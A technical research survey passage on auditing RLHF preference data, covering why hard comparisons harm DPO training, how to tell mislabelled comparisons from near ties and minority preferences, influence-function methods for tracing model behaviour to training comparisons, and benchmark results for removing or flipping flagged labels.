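Gao and colleagues concluded that label noise was not the main reason hard comparisons do damage. They flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a fairly clean dataset of about 7,000 comparisons, and trained Mistral-7B on the result. Flipping should have helped if the labels were wrong, but performance still dropped when the model reached the hard comparisons. It also dropped when they mixed random comparisons into every batch, to avoid an abrupt change from easy to hard, and when they changed the learning rate.

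The flipping test is limited because flipping corrects the wrong labels in a set but spoils the right ones, so it reduces errors only if more than half the labels were wrong. The hardest 40% of Argilla is about 2,800 comparisons. Suppose 700 of them are mislabelled, which would be a tenth of the whole dataset. After flipping, those 700 would be right and the other 2,100 wrong, so the model should do no better. The test therefore suggests that most labels in the hardest 40% are right, but it can't rule out that most in the hardest 2% are wrong.

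The examples that Gao and colleagues print suggest that a hard comparison may still have a correct label. Around the 60th percentile of difficulty, where performance started to fall, the examples are correctly labelled but the tasks are demanding. One task is to add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and another is to translate from Japanese to Filipino. In an example from the very top of the ranking, the task is to add punctuation to a travel headline. The rejected response only adds the punctuation, while the chosen one goes on to describe fjords and glaciers. Gao and colleagues consider this comparison mislabelled. They show only three comparisons per level, too few to estimate an error rate.

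An experiment on UltraFeedback gives better evidence. Flipping only the labels that ArmoRM, an independent reward model, identified as wrong raised the win rate by 0.6 points for Mistral-7B and 0.4 for Llama-3-8B, while dropping the hard half of the data raised it by 16.4 and 9.8. Unless ArmoRM missed most of the errors, wrong labels explain only a small part of the harm from hard examples.

Gao and colleagues also varied model size, training Qwen-2.5 models on increasing shares of the Argilla dataset, with the easiest comparisons added first. Performance peaked at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. Model size doesn't affect whether a label is correct, so the comparisons that helped only the larger models were probably demanding rather than mislabeled. Larger models might instead tolerate wrong labels better, which would move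 the peak in the same direction.

Dropping hard comparisons can also make a model worse at some tasks. Mistral-7B scored 30.4% on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, after ordinary DPO, but 14.5% after Selective DPO. When Gao and colleagues kept 60% of the data instead of 50%, the score recovered to 28.6%. Some of the drop came from correct answers in the wrong format, but they also attribute some of it to removing difficult comparisons, many of which involve mathematics.

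Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, did the reverse and trained only on the hardest 10%. They ranked comparisons by their margin under a Llama-3 model that had already been through preference training, and kept those with the lowest margins, including any negative ones. They ran DPO on four datasets and measured two win rates for each. The hardest 10% beat a random 10% on all eight win rates. It also beat the full dataset on seven, but this is weaker evidence because the random 10% beat the full dataset on four. If most of the hardest labels had been wrong, training on them should have worked worse than training on a random 10%.

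Qi and colleagues' result seems to contradict Gao and colleagues', possibly because the two teams measured difficulty with different models. Gao and colleagues took the model they wanted to tune, trained copies of it on one half of the dataset, and used them to measure difficulty in the other half. Qi and colleagues used one separately tuned model for all four datasets. A comparison that is hard for one model may be easy for another, so a list of the hardest comparisons means little unless the auditor also records which model was used.

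### When negative margins do mark errors

On Anthropic-HH, low margins are much better evidence of error. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders and averaged each comparison's margin across them. About 25% of the comparisons had a negative average, even though all ten models had trained on them. In one comparison, with an average of −5.86, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one", and the rejected one gives a paragraph of sensible advice.

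The researchers then sorted a validation set by average margin and had GPT-4 label it again. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label on 16.4% of the 500 comparisons with the lowest margins, 54.4% of those near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. Averaging matters most for comparisons with very low or very high margins, because the ten models' margins varied more there than in the middle.

They also tested flipping labels. A reward model trained on only the lowest 20% did worse than guessing, and flipping those labels improved its accuracy. The difference from Gao and colleagues' result is not very surprising, because Anthropic-HH is noisier than Argilla and 20% is a narrower band than 40%. Wrong labels could plausibly be the majority in the 20% from Anthropic-HH but not in the 40% from Argilla.

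The two tests also measured success differently. Gao and colleagues judged the answers of a tuned language model, while *Secrets* measured how well a reward model predicted labels. The same pool of crowdworkers labeled the training set and the original validation set. If some of the flipped labels were honest minority preferences, flipping them would also bring the reward model closer to the majority view and raise its accuracy.

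Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, studied comparisons that a reward model fails to fit even after training on them. They used two public reward models, one trained on three datasets and the other on those three plus Anthropic-HH. The first model gave a positive margin to 57% of Anthropic-HH comparisons and the second to 74%, so the second still got 26% wrong. Revel and colleagues then used GPT-4 to judge which response was more helpful or harmless.

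| Margin without Anthropic-HH training | Margin with it | Share of comparisons | GPT-4 agrees with the label, where it has a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 48% | 86% |
| Negative | Positive | 26% | 74% |
| Positive | Negative | 8% | 47% |
| Negative | Negative | 18% | 34% |

Most comparisons in the bottom row may be near ties rather than clear labeling errors. GPT-4 saw no difference between the two responses in 73% of the whole dataset. If the same share applies to the bottom row, GPT-4 would reject the label in about 18 of every 100 comparisons there, support it in 9 and have no preference in 73. In a near tie, a small change in either score can reverse the sign of the margin. Revel and colleagues also read some comparisons and often could not tell the responses apart.

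GPT-4 and the reward models may also share biases, since they are all language models trained on a lot of similar text. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated judges.

Near ties are easier to recognise than wrong labels. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 judge 512 comparisons from Anthropic-HH twelve times each. They sorted the comparisons by the absolute size of the margin. Among the fifth of comparisons with the smallest margins, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all twelve times on fewer than 40%, and it matched the dataset's label less than half the time. Among the fifth with the largest margins, it was unanimous on more than half and matched the label 83% of the time.

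An auditor can thus identify many near ties by their small margins and split verdicts. Using human annotators for this would be very expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that when opinion is evenly divided, estimating the split to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 97 annotations of a single comparison.

A near tie can still be useful for training. Pang and colleagues defined difficulty by the gap between the two responses' ratings in UltraFeedback, and found that DPO worked worse on comparisons with smaller gaps. But training the model to imitate the chosen responses from the hardest comparisons gave a higher length-corrected win rate than discarding those comparisons. This makes sense if both responses are about equally good, because the model then learns very little from the ranking, but either response is a decent example to copy.

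### Minority preferences

Suppose 100 people judge the same two responses, and 80 prefer A while 20 prefer B. A reward model that fits these labels as well as possible gives A a probability of 80%, which corresponds to a margin of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Each label for B then has a margin of −1.39 and a loss of 1.61, compared with a loss of 0.22 for each label for A.

Now suppose all 100 people prefer A, but 20 of them click the wrong button. The dataset is the same, so the margins, the losses and the order in which a model learns the comparisons are the same too. No score computed from the texts and labels alone can distinguish these two cases, however many models the auditor trains.

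*No Preference Left Behind* turned survey questions about global issues into synthetic dialogues, with preferred answers that followed the real distribution of opinion in the United States, Pakistan or South Africa. During DPO training of two small language models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, the margins for minority preferences fell, just as an auditor would expect of wrong labels.

DPO reduces the minority's influence even if nobody removes its comparisons. For Pythia-2.8B and the American data, the researchers measured the distance between the model's distribution of opinions and the survey's, where 0 means identical. The distance was 0.12 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.35 after DPO. The DPO formula helps explain why. At the ideal solution, a margin of 1.39 multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by exp(1.39/β), which is about a million when β is 0.1. A model that started out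 equally likely to write either response would almost never write B, even though a fifth of people prefer it.

Deleting the minority's comparisons makes this worse, because the 20 labels for B keep the margin from growing beyond 1.39. Without them, every label favours A, and the margin keeps growing until training stops. In one of the survey questions, about the European Union's response to climate change, 56% of respondents said it was doing a somewhat good job and 8% said it was doing a very bad one. A filter that removes low-margin comparisons would tend to remove those from the 8%, and people who hold that view would then use a model trained as though nobody held it. Flipping their labels would be worse still, because it would record them as preferring the answer they rejected.

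The auditor might not notice, because average loss would fall and a reward model would predict the remaining labels more accurately, just as if the auditor had removed mistakes. If the same group of people is in the minority on many questions, the filter could remove most of what distinguishes their preferences from everyone else's.

Carelessness doesn't explain all disagreement of this kind. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports on a hate-speech dataset whose annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. On posts at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, annotators who chose different labels highlighted the same words about as often as those who agreed. The annotators who disagreed had apparently noticed the same things but judged them differently. Models trained on the data predicted the majority label on about 70% of the disputed posts.

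### Telling the causes apart

An auditor needs information beyond the comparison itself to distinguish a minority preference from a mistake. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines an error as a label that somebody gave for an invalid reason. Annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs, explained each label, and then judged whether the explanations were valid. GPT-4 was better at finding the errors than the other software tested, but still worse than people.

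Annotators' backgrounds can also help. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) uses them to separate disagreement between groups from random noise. On synthetic data, this recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining annotations. But most public preference datasets can't support either approach. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that the major ones have a single annotator per comparison or merge several judgements into one label.

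A separate quality grade for each response is easier to get. The pipeline in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes a comparison if the chosen response has a lower grade than the rejected one, and treats such cases as verifiable errors. A lower grade shows only that the grader and the annotator disagree. If the grader shares the majority's taste, the check will also remove minority preferences.

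To check whether a hard comparison is demanding rather than mislabeled, the auditor can try a larger model. Gao and colleagues found that comparisons easy for a small Qwen model were usually easy for larger ones, and that comparisons hard for a large model were usually hard for smaller ones. A comparison that is hard at 3 billion parameters and easy at 14 billion is therefore more likely to be demanding than mislabeled. One that stays hard at every size could still be mislabeled, contested or too difficult for all the models.

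Rare comparisons should have a high loss when held out, because the model has seen nothing similar. They should become easy once the model trains on them, because no similar comparisons contradict them. Second-split forgetting uses this difference in images and film reviews, but nobody seems to have tested it on preference data.

The table below lists the pattern to expect for each cause. The entries for wrong labels and near ties are based mainly on Anthropic-HH, and those for minority preferences on synthetic opinions. Several entries for demanding and rare comparisons are inferences.

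| Cause | Held-out loss | Margin after training on the comparison | Repeated verdicts from a capable judge | Separable from a wrong label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | High | Often negative, unless the model memorises it | Consistently against the label | – |
| Contested: near tie | Around 0.69 | Near zero, with either sign | Split | Mostly, by the size of the margin and the split verdicts |
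| Contested: minority preference | High | Negative, and may keep falling during DPO | Against the label if the judge shares the majority's view | No, without reasons or information about annotators |
| Demanding | High for small models, lower for large ones | Varies with the model's ability | For the label, if the judge can do the task | Partly, with a larger model or an expert |
| Rare | High | Positive once the model has learned it | For the label | Perhaps, by comparing held-out and trained margins |

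## How do influence estimates link one comparison to a model's behaviour?

An auditor can't tell from a comparison's loss whether that comparison made the model more flattering, less accurate or neither. The direct test is to retrain the model without the comparison and measure its behaviour again, but repeating this for every comparison in a dataset of 100,000 would take 100,000 training runs. An influence estimate avoids the retraining by using calculus to approximate how a chosen measurement would change if one training comparison counted slightly more. The measurement is usually the model's loss on a small trusted set of comparisons, called the target set.

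Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, mostly for small linear models. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

### Giving one comparison extra weight

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on a training example z when the model has weights θ, and let R(θ) be the average loss over all n training examples. Training finds the weights that minimise R. Now give z a small extra weight ε, so that training would minimise

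R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Call the new best weights θ(ε). At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which lists the slope with respect to each weight. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H · dθ/dε + g(example) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ · g(example)

Here g(example) is the gradient of the loss on z. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The last step is to multiply this shift in the weights by the gradient of the target loss:

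influence = −g(target) · H⁻¹ · g(example)

Comparing the two gradients shows whether the training example and the target set would push the weights in the same direction. H⁻¹ accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training data. One example can move the weights a long way where the average loss is flat, but not where it curves steeply, because moving them there would raise the loss on many other examples.

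With this sign convention, a positive influence means that extra weight on the comparison raises the target loss, so the comparison is harmful. Other papers reverse the sign, or measure the probability of a response instead of a loss, so an auditor should check the convention before sorting a list. Deleting one of n comparisons is the same as setting its ε to −1/n. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, deleting one with an influence of +0.28 should therefore lower the target loss by 0.000028. Such a small change would be very hard to distinguish from random variation between training runs, so auditors mostly use influence to rank comparisons.

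The derivation assumes that R is smooth and strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. A linear reward model meets these conditions if its training includes a small penalty on large weights. A neural network doesn't, because it usually has many equally good sets of weights, joined by flat directions in which H can't be inverted. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss may then curve downwards in some directions. The usual fix is damping, which replaces H with H + λI to add a small number λ to the curvature in every direction. Many researchers also replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature.

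### A reward model with two features

Suppose a reward model scores responses on two features, correctness and agreement with the user, and its trained weights are θ = (1, 0.5). In one training comparison, the chosen response is 0.5 lower than the rejected one on correctness and 1 higher on agreement. The feature difference, chosen minus rejected, is (−0.5, 1), and the margin is 1 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.

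For a linear model, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is −σ(−margin) times the feature difference. Here the gradient is −0.5 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.25, −0.5). Training moves the weights against the gradient, so this comparison lowers the weight on correctness and raises the weight on agreement.

The target set holds one comparison, in which the chosen response is more correct by 1 and agrees with the user less by 1. Its feature difference is (1, −1), its margin is 0.5, and its gradient is −0.378 × (1, −1) = (−0.378, 0.378). If H is the identity matrix, which means equal curvature in both directions and no interaction between them, then

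influence = −((−0.378 × 0.25) + (0.378 × −0.5)) = +0.28

The training comparison therefore raises the target loss. After a single training step with a step size of 0.1, the weights become (0.975, 0.55) and the target loss rises from 0.474 to 0.503. This increase of 0.029 is close to the predicted 0.028.

Swapping the label on this training comparison leaves its margin at 0 and its loss at 0.69, so every difficulty score would be the same for both versions. Its influence, however, becomes −0.28, because the influence formula multiplies the push that determines difficulty, σ(−margin), by how well the comparison's direction matches the target's.

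Curvature can change which comparison looks more harmful. Take a second training comparison whose chosen response is 0.8 less correct than the rejected one and agrees with the user equally. Its gradient is (0.552, 0). With H as the identity, its influence is +0.21, so it looks less harmful than the first. But suppose few comparisons in the dataset differ much in correctness, so the loss has a curvature of 0.05 along correctness and 0.2 along agreement. The influences become +2.8 for the first comparison and +4.2 for the second. The second now looks more harmful because the rest of the data only weakly constrains the correctness weight, so a comparison that lowers this weight has a larger effect.

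### Avoiding the inverse

H has one row and one column for every trainable weight. Min and colleagues trained 42 million weights in their reward model, so H would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries, and no practical method constructs it in full. An auditor also saves a lot of work by computing H⁻¹ · g(target) once for the whole target set, then taking one dot product with the gradient of each training comparison.

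The conjugate gradient method finds H⁻¹ · g(target) by searching for the vector x that satisfies H · x = g(target). It starts from a guess and repeatedly uses the remaining error to choose the next step. It needs only products of H with a vector, each of which software can compute in about the time an ordinary gradient takes. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) applied this method to a reward model with about 1.2 million trainable weights, estimating each product from a batch of 20 comparisons. LiSSA, a related method, uses the series 1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …, which also holds for matrices when the curvature is suitably scaled. If h is 0.5, the first four terms add up to 1.875, and the full series gives 2. Each further term requires another product, and accurate answers often take thousands of them.

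DataInf, which Kwon and colleagues published in 2023, needs no repeated steps. It treats H as an average over training examples of the matrix v vᵀ + λI, where v is an example's gradient. Inverting the average is hard, but each term on its own has a simple inverse:

(v vᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) · (I − v vᵀ/(λ + v · v))

DataInf inverts each term separately and averages the results, which reduces the calculation to dot products between gradients. This is an approximation, because the average of the inverses usually differs from the inverse of the average. For 1 and 3, the first is 0.67 and the second is 0.5. The theoretical upper bound on DataInf's error grows with the square of the number of weights in a layer, so the method suits LoRA, which trains few weights, better than training all the weights.

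Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of H has a trillion entries. EK-FAC treats the layers as separate and starts by assuming that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. The trillion entries can then be computed from two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, which are easy to invert. Because the assumption makes the curvature somewhat inaccurate, EK-FAC keeps the directions implied by the two matrices but measures the curvature along each one again. Its estimates were about as accurate as LiSSA's, and it was much faster. The study covered only pretrained models, before any tuning on preferences.

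The simplest method, called gradient similarity, takes the least compute because it ignores curvature and sets H to the identity, as in the first calculation above. *PRISM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known method of this kind, LESS, which picks instruction-tuning examples whose gradients line up with those of target examples.

The influence formula uses gradients from the finished model, which causes trouble when the model has memorised a mislabelled comparison. If the margin has reached +4, the push is only 0.018, so the gradient is tiny and the comparison may look harmless. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses checkpoints saved during training instead. A training step with learning rate η moves the weights by −η · g(example), which changes the target loss by about −η · g(target) · g(example). TracIn adds up these products over the checkpoints,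 leaving out the minus sign:

TracIn score = sum over checkpoints of η · g(target) · g(example)

A negative score therefore marks a harmful comparison. In the two-feature example, suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the auditor saved checkpoints at θ = (0, 0), (0.5, 0.3) and (1, 0.5). The products of the gradients at these checkpoints are −0.375, −0.329 and −0.283. Their sum multiplied by the learning rate gives a score of −0.099.

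TracIn uses training dynamics more fully than the other influence methods described here. Each term in its score multiplies the comparison's push at one checkpoint, which EL2N measures, by how well the comparison agrees with the target set at that checkpoint. A comparison that was harmful early in training therefore still gets a bad score, even if it later became easy. However, the auditor has to compute gradients for the whole dataset at every checkpoint.

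### Compressing gradients

All these methods compare gradients, and each gradient contains one number per trainable weight. Storing 100,000 gradients at full size would take up to 16 terabytes, so Min and colleagues use random projection to compress each one from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. They shuffle the entries, multiply them by random factors, and add them up within equal-sized bins, using the same shuffle and factors for every gradient.

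This compression preserves dot products on average. The two gradients from the example, (0.25, −0.5) and (−0.378, 0.378), have a dot product of −0.28. Suppose each is compressed into a single bin by giving its two entries random plus or minus signs and adding them, with the same signs used for both gradients. If both entries get the same sign, the compressed gradients are −0.25 and 0 (or both with the sign flipped), and their product is 0. If the entries get opposite signs, the compressed gradients are 0.75 and −0.756 (or both with the sign flipped), and their product is −0.57. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is −0.28, which matches the original dot product. One bin gives a very noisy estimate, but with 65,000 bins the errors largely cancel.

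Grosse and colleagues used a different kind of compression, storing each target gradient as a low-rank matrix, the product of two thin matrices. They found that a rank of 32 caused almost no error. They could then hold hundreds of targets in memory and compute each training gradient only once for all of them.

### Reward models, DPO and PPO

Nothing in the derivation depends on a particular loss. For a reward model, an auditor inserts the Bradley-Terry loss. For DPO, the auditor inserts the DPO loss, whose gradient is

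g = −σ(−margin) · β · (∇log π(chosen|x) − ∇log π(rejected|x))

Influence estimates are harder to apply to PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that traditional RLHF uses, because the comparisons never enter the language model's own loss. The language model writes new responses and the reward model scores them, so the comparisons affect the language model only through the reward model.

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) tuned four language models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and then applied either PPO or DPO. On average across the models and both algorithms, results on an ethics test improved by 31%, but the models agreed with stereotypes 150% more, their accuracy on a truthfulness test fell by 25%, and they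 leaked private information 12% more. Toxicity hardly changed.

They traced these changes to the data with DataInf, using the ordinary language-modelling loss for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model's loss for PPO, and the DPO loss for DPO. Their target pairs were the model's own responses from before and after each stage. They then reversed the sign of each influence, divided it by the largest in the dataset, and averaged the results. For the two larger models, the averages ran from about −0.02 to 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1.

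Most of the rise in stereotyping and most of the fall in truthfulness came from supervised fine-tuning, which does not use the rejected responses. A chosen response can be better than the rejected one and still be a bad text to imitate. An auditor who used only the preference loss would have looked for the cause in the wrong stage.

The attributions have weaker support than the measurements of behaviour. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju use the match between their average scores and the observed changes as a cross-check, but they don't report retraining without the comparisons they blamed. They also picked suspicious comparisons by hand and then looked up the scores. One of these, about whether blonde people are really dumb, includes a response that calls some stereotypes well-founded. Agreement with intuition on hand-picked cases is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many harmless comparisons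 score just as badly. For PPO, the estimate covers the comparisons' effect on the reward model but not the effect of the reinforcement learning that followed.

They also call the use of influence here theoretically sound because the losses are all convex. The Bradley-Terry and DPO losses are convex in the margin, but the derivation needs a loss that is convex in the weights. A neural network's margin is a nonlinear function of its weights, so convexity in the margin doesn't guarantee convexity in the weights.

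### The target set decides what counts as harm

Suppose the target comparison in the two-feature example is replaced by one in which both responses are equally correct and the chosen one agrees with the user more. Its feature difference is (0, 1) and its gradient (0, −0.378). The same training comparison now has an influence of −0.19, so the auditor would class it as helpful. Influence measures harm to whatever the target set rewards, so a target set that rewards sycophancy would lead the auditor to flag honest comparisons.

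Min and colleagues built a separate target set for each type of biased label. To find labels that favoured length, they collected 2,629 comparisons whose chosen responses were helpful and short. To find labels that favoured sycophancy, they collected 171 whose chosen responses were helpful and objective. These targeted sets detected the biased labels better than a general validation set, and about 50 comparisons were enough. The source of the target set mattered more than its size. When they took the target set from HelpSteer2 but the training data came from Anthropic-HH, the AUC was only 0.620.

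A target set can also represent one expert's judgement. In another experiment, Min and colleagues simulated two labellers, Alice and Bob, who rated responses by weighting correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently. Alice, the expert, labelled 432 comparisons and Bob labelled 8,218. They computed the influence of Bob's comparisons on the loss over Alice's, and used the most helpful and most harmful ones to adjust Bob's weights. Bob's agreement with Alice's labels rose by 15.8%. "Harmful" here meant only that Bob's priorities differed from Alice's. If a target set comes from people who share the majority's taste, minority preferences will count as harmful in the same way.

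Most methods weight every target example equally. PRISM weights each one by the probability the model already gives the target response over an alternative, so a target at 90% counts three times as much as one at 30%. Lin, Chen and colleagues tested this on training examples with a single response each, selecting 5% of about 270,000 to train on. They compared PRISM with random selection and five other methods, including LESS, on four models and five benchmark scores, and PRISM had the best or joint best result in 15 of 20 cases. When they searched for training examples that had made a model dishonest, dropping the weights lowered the AUC in all eight settings. The training data and the influence formula stayed the same, so the drop came entirely from how they combined the targets.

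An auditor with no trusted comparisons can compute each example's influence on its own loss. Koh and Liang tried this on 4,147 emails after flipping 10% of the spam labels. Checking the emails in order of self-influence found the flipped labels faster than checking those with the highest training loss first. Self-influence takes less compute than held-out loss, which measures how badly the model predicts an example it hasn't trained on. But because self-influence approximates held-out loss, it can't separate a wrong label from a minority preference any better.

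### Do the estimates match retraining?

For simple models, influence estimates accurately predict the effect of removing a training example. Koh and Liang removed images one at a time from a logistic regression's training set, retrained the model each time, and found that the change in loss closely matched the estimate. On a small neural network with 2,616 weights, the correlation between estimated and actual changes was still 0.86, although the loss wasn't convex and training hadn't converged.

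Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that this success didn't carry over well to larger networks. They began with a dataset of iris flowers, small enough to compute H exactly. The rank correlation between influence and retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network's layers from 8 units to 50 cut the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Because H was exact for these networks, a better way of inverting it would not have helped.

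Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates are fairly accurate, but for a different quantity than the effect of retraining. Retraining usually starts from random weights and can end at a different minimum, while an influence estimate describes a small shift from the finished model. Damping also holds the weights close to their current values. If the original training stopped early, a retrained model may differ partly because it trained for longer. These three differences accounted for most of the mismatch between the estimates and retraining. The errors from treating the change as linear and from approximating H⁻¹ were much smaller.

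Influence estimates approximate what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. This function measures how the finished model would change if one example lost its weight, while penalties discouraged changes in the model's other predictions and in its parameters. They deleted 20 random images, one at a time, from a set of handwritten digits and compared influence estimates with three definitions of the true effect. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

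| Network | Retraining from the start | Further training from the finished model | Local question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Under this reply, the mathematics holds, but an auditor loses much of what they want. Somebody who deletes comparisons and trains a new model is in the situation shown in the first column, where the correlations are close to zero. The test may explain part of this, because deleting one random image changes almost nothing and chance differences between runs can hide the effect. Basu and colleagues found that even retraining gave noisy answers on ImageNet, a very large image dataset. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, also re-examined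 the metrics and procedures that earlier researchers had used to validate influence. Bae and colleagues argue that the local answer is good enough to find mislabelled examples, because this doesn't require predicting their effects exactly. But they also found that the linear approximation gets much worse as more examples are removed, and an audit may remove thousands.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones, then asked which training examples had caused the model's harmful answers. The top choice of DataInf, an influence-function method, was a harmful example only 7.3% of the time. Picking the training example whose internal representation was most similar to the harmful answer succeeded 97.7% of the time. DataInf reached 92.5% when half of the training examples were harmful,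 so it failed when harmful examples were rare, which is when an auditor most needs it.

They offer three explanations: the approximation of H⁻¹ is poor, it's unclear when fine-tuning has converged, and changes in weights don't reliably predict changes in behaviour. As evidence for the third, they point out that harmful and harmless training data moved the weights by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply with dangerous requests. This explanation seems the weakest, because the influence formula depends on the direction of the move as well as its length, so two moves of equal length can have opposite effects on a target loss.

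Their more serious argument about H⁻¹ is that when a model has many weights and the loss curves in only a few directions, damping makes (H + λI)⁻¹ almost the same as I/λ. An elaborate influence method would then rank examples just as gradient similarity does. In their tests, LiSSA and gradient similarity gave nearly identical results in most cases. But their error formula implies that the two matrices are close only if the curvature is small compared with λ, which need not be true in the directions that matter most for the training data.

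Fein and Aranguiz-Dias's experiment on preference data suggests that curvature can matter. They ranked about 8,500 comparisons between short summaries by influence and by gradient similarity. The two rankings agreed strongly on the most harmful comparisons but hardly better than chance on the most helpful. Gradient similarity identified the helpful ones better. Removing the 30% it rated most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% rated most helpful by influence reduced it to about 56%. The experiment used one small model and left out the summarised posts, so the results may not extend to ordinary chat data.

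Nobody has checked influence estimates on a large preference dataset by retraining the model without each comparison in turn, because that would take far too much compute. Min and colleagues tested whether influence estimates could find labels they had flipped, and the estimates did better than the other detectors they tried. An estimate can pass that test even if it gets the size of every effect wrong, as long as it ranks the flipped comparisons near the top.

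## Does removing or flipping flagged comparisons improve the model?

The simplest ways to treat suspicious comparisons are to remove them or flip their labels. Nobody knows the true labels in a real dataset, so researchers usually judge a treatment by training one model on the original data and another on the cleaned data, then comparing the two models' answers.

If the model trained on the cleaned data is better, the cleaning was useful, but the removed labels weren't necessarily wrong. They may have marked near ties, or been correct labels on tasks too hard for the model. Removing tasks that were too hard seems to explain most of the gain from Selective DPO. Training on less data can also help by itself, as training on a random tenth of the data sometimes did in Qi and colleagues' experiments. And if reward models are used both to choose what to remove and to grade the answers, the cleaned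 data may just agree better with the grader's scores, even when the grader is a different reward model.

### Thirteen methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They cleaned Anthropic-HH, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF (responses to harmful prompts), then trained Llama-3-8B on each cleaned version, first to imitate the chosen responses and then with DPO. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the models' answers. GPT-4o also compared their answers to 200 prompts with those of the model trained on uncleaned data.

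None of the 13 methods uses data maps, forgetting counts or influence. The closest is the reward gap, which averages a comparison's margin over eight models trained on the same dataset from different random seeds and flags the comparisons with the lowest averages. Another method flags a comparison if most of six public reward models score the rejected response higher, and a stricter version requires all six to. Another uses GPT-4o as the judge. The remaining methods use rules of thumb, such as keeping only the most complex prompts. The table gives the average reward of the final model's answers.

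| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
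| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Removing comparisons by majority vote gave the highest reward on all four datasets, though the gain was small on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. When Yeh and Li repeated the removal with four other base models, the reward rose for every model on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight cases on the other two datasets.

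Using the reward gap to choose which comparisons to remove helped much less. The 6.33 on Anthropic-HH comes from removing 30% of the data, the best of four rates. Removing 10%, 20% and 40% gave 6.14, 5.93 and 6.06, so there is no clear trend, and much of the gain could be chance variation between training runs. On UltraFeedback, every removal rate lowered the reward, to 3.99 after removing 10% and to 3.73 after removing 40%. An auditor who deletes everything at the bottom of a data map may therefore make the model worse.

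Cleaning did the most damage on PKU-SafeRLHF, where removing the comparisons that all six reward models rejected cut the reward from 6.32 to 3.27. Removal by majority vote deleted those same comparisons and more, yet it raised the reward to 8.48. If the flagged labels were simply wrong, removing the clearest cases shouldn't have nearly halved the reward. GPT-4o's judgments suggest less harm, with the model trained after unanimous-vote removal winning or tying 52.5% of the time, but even a slightly worse model can exceed 50% when ties are included.

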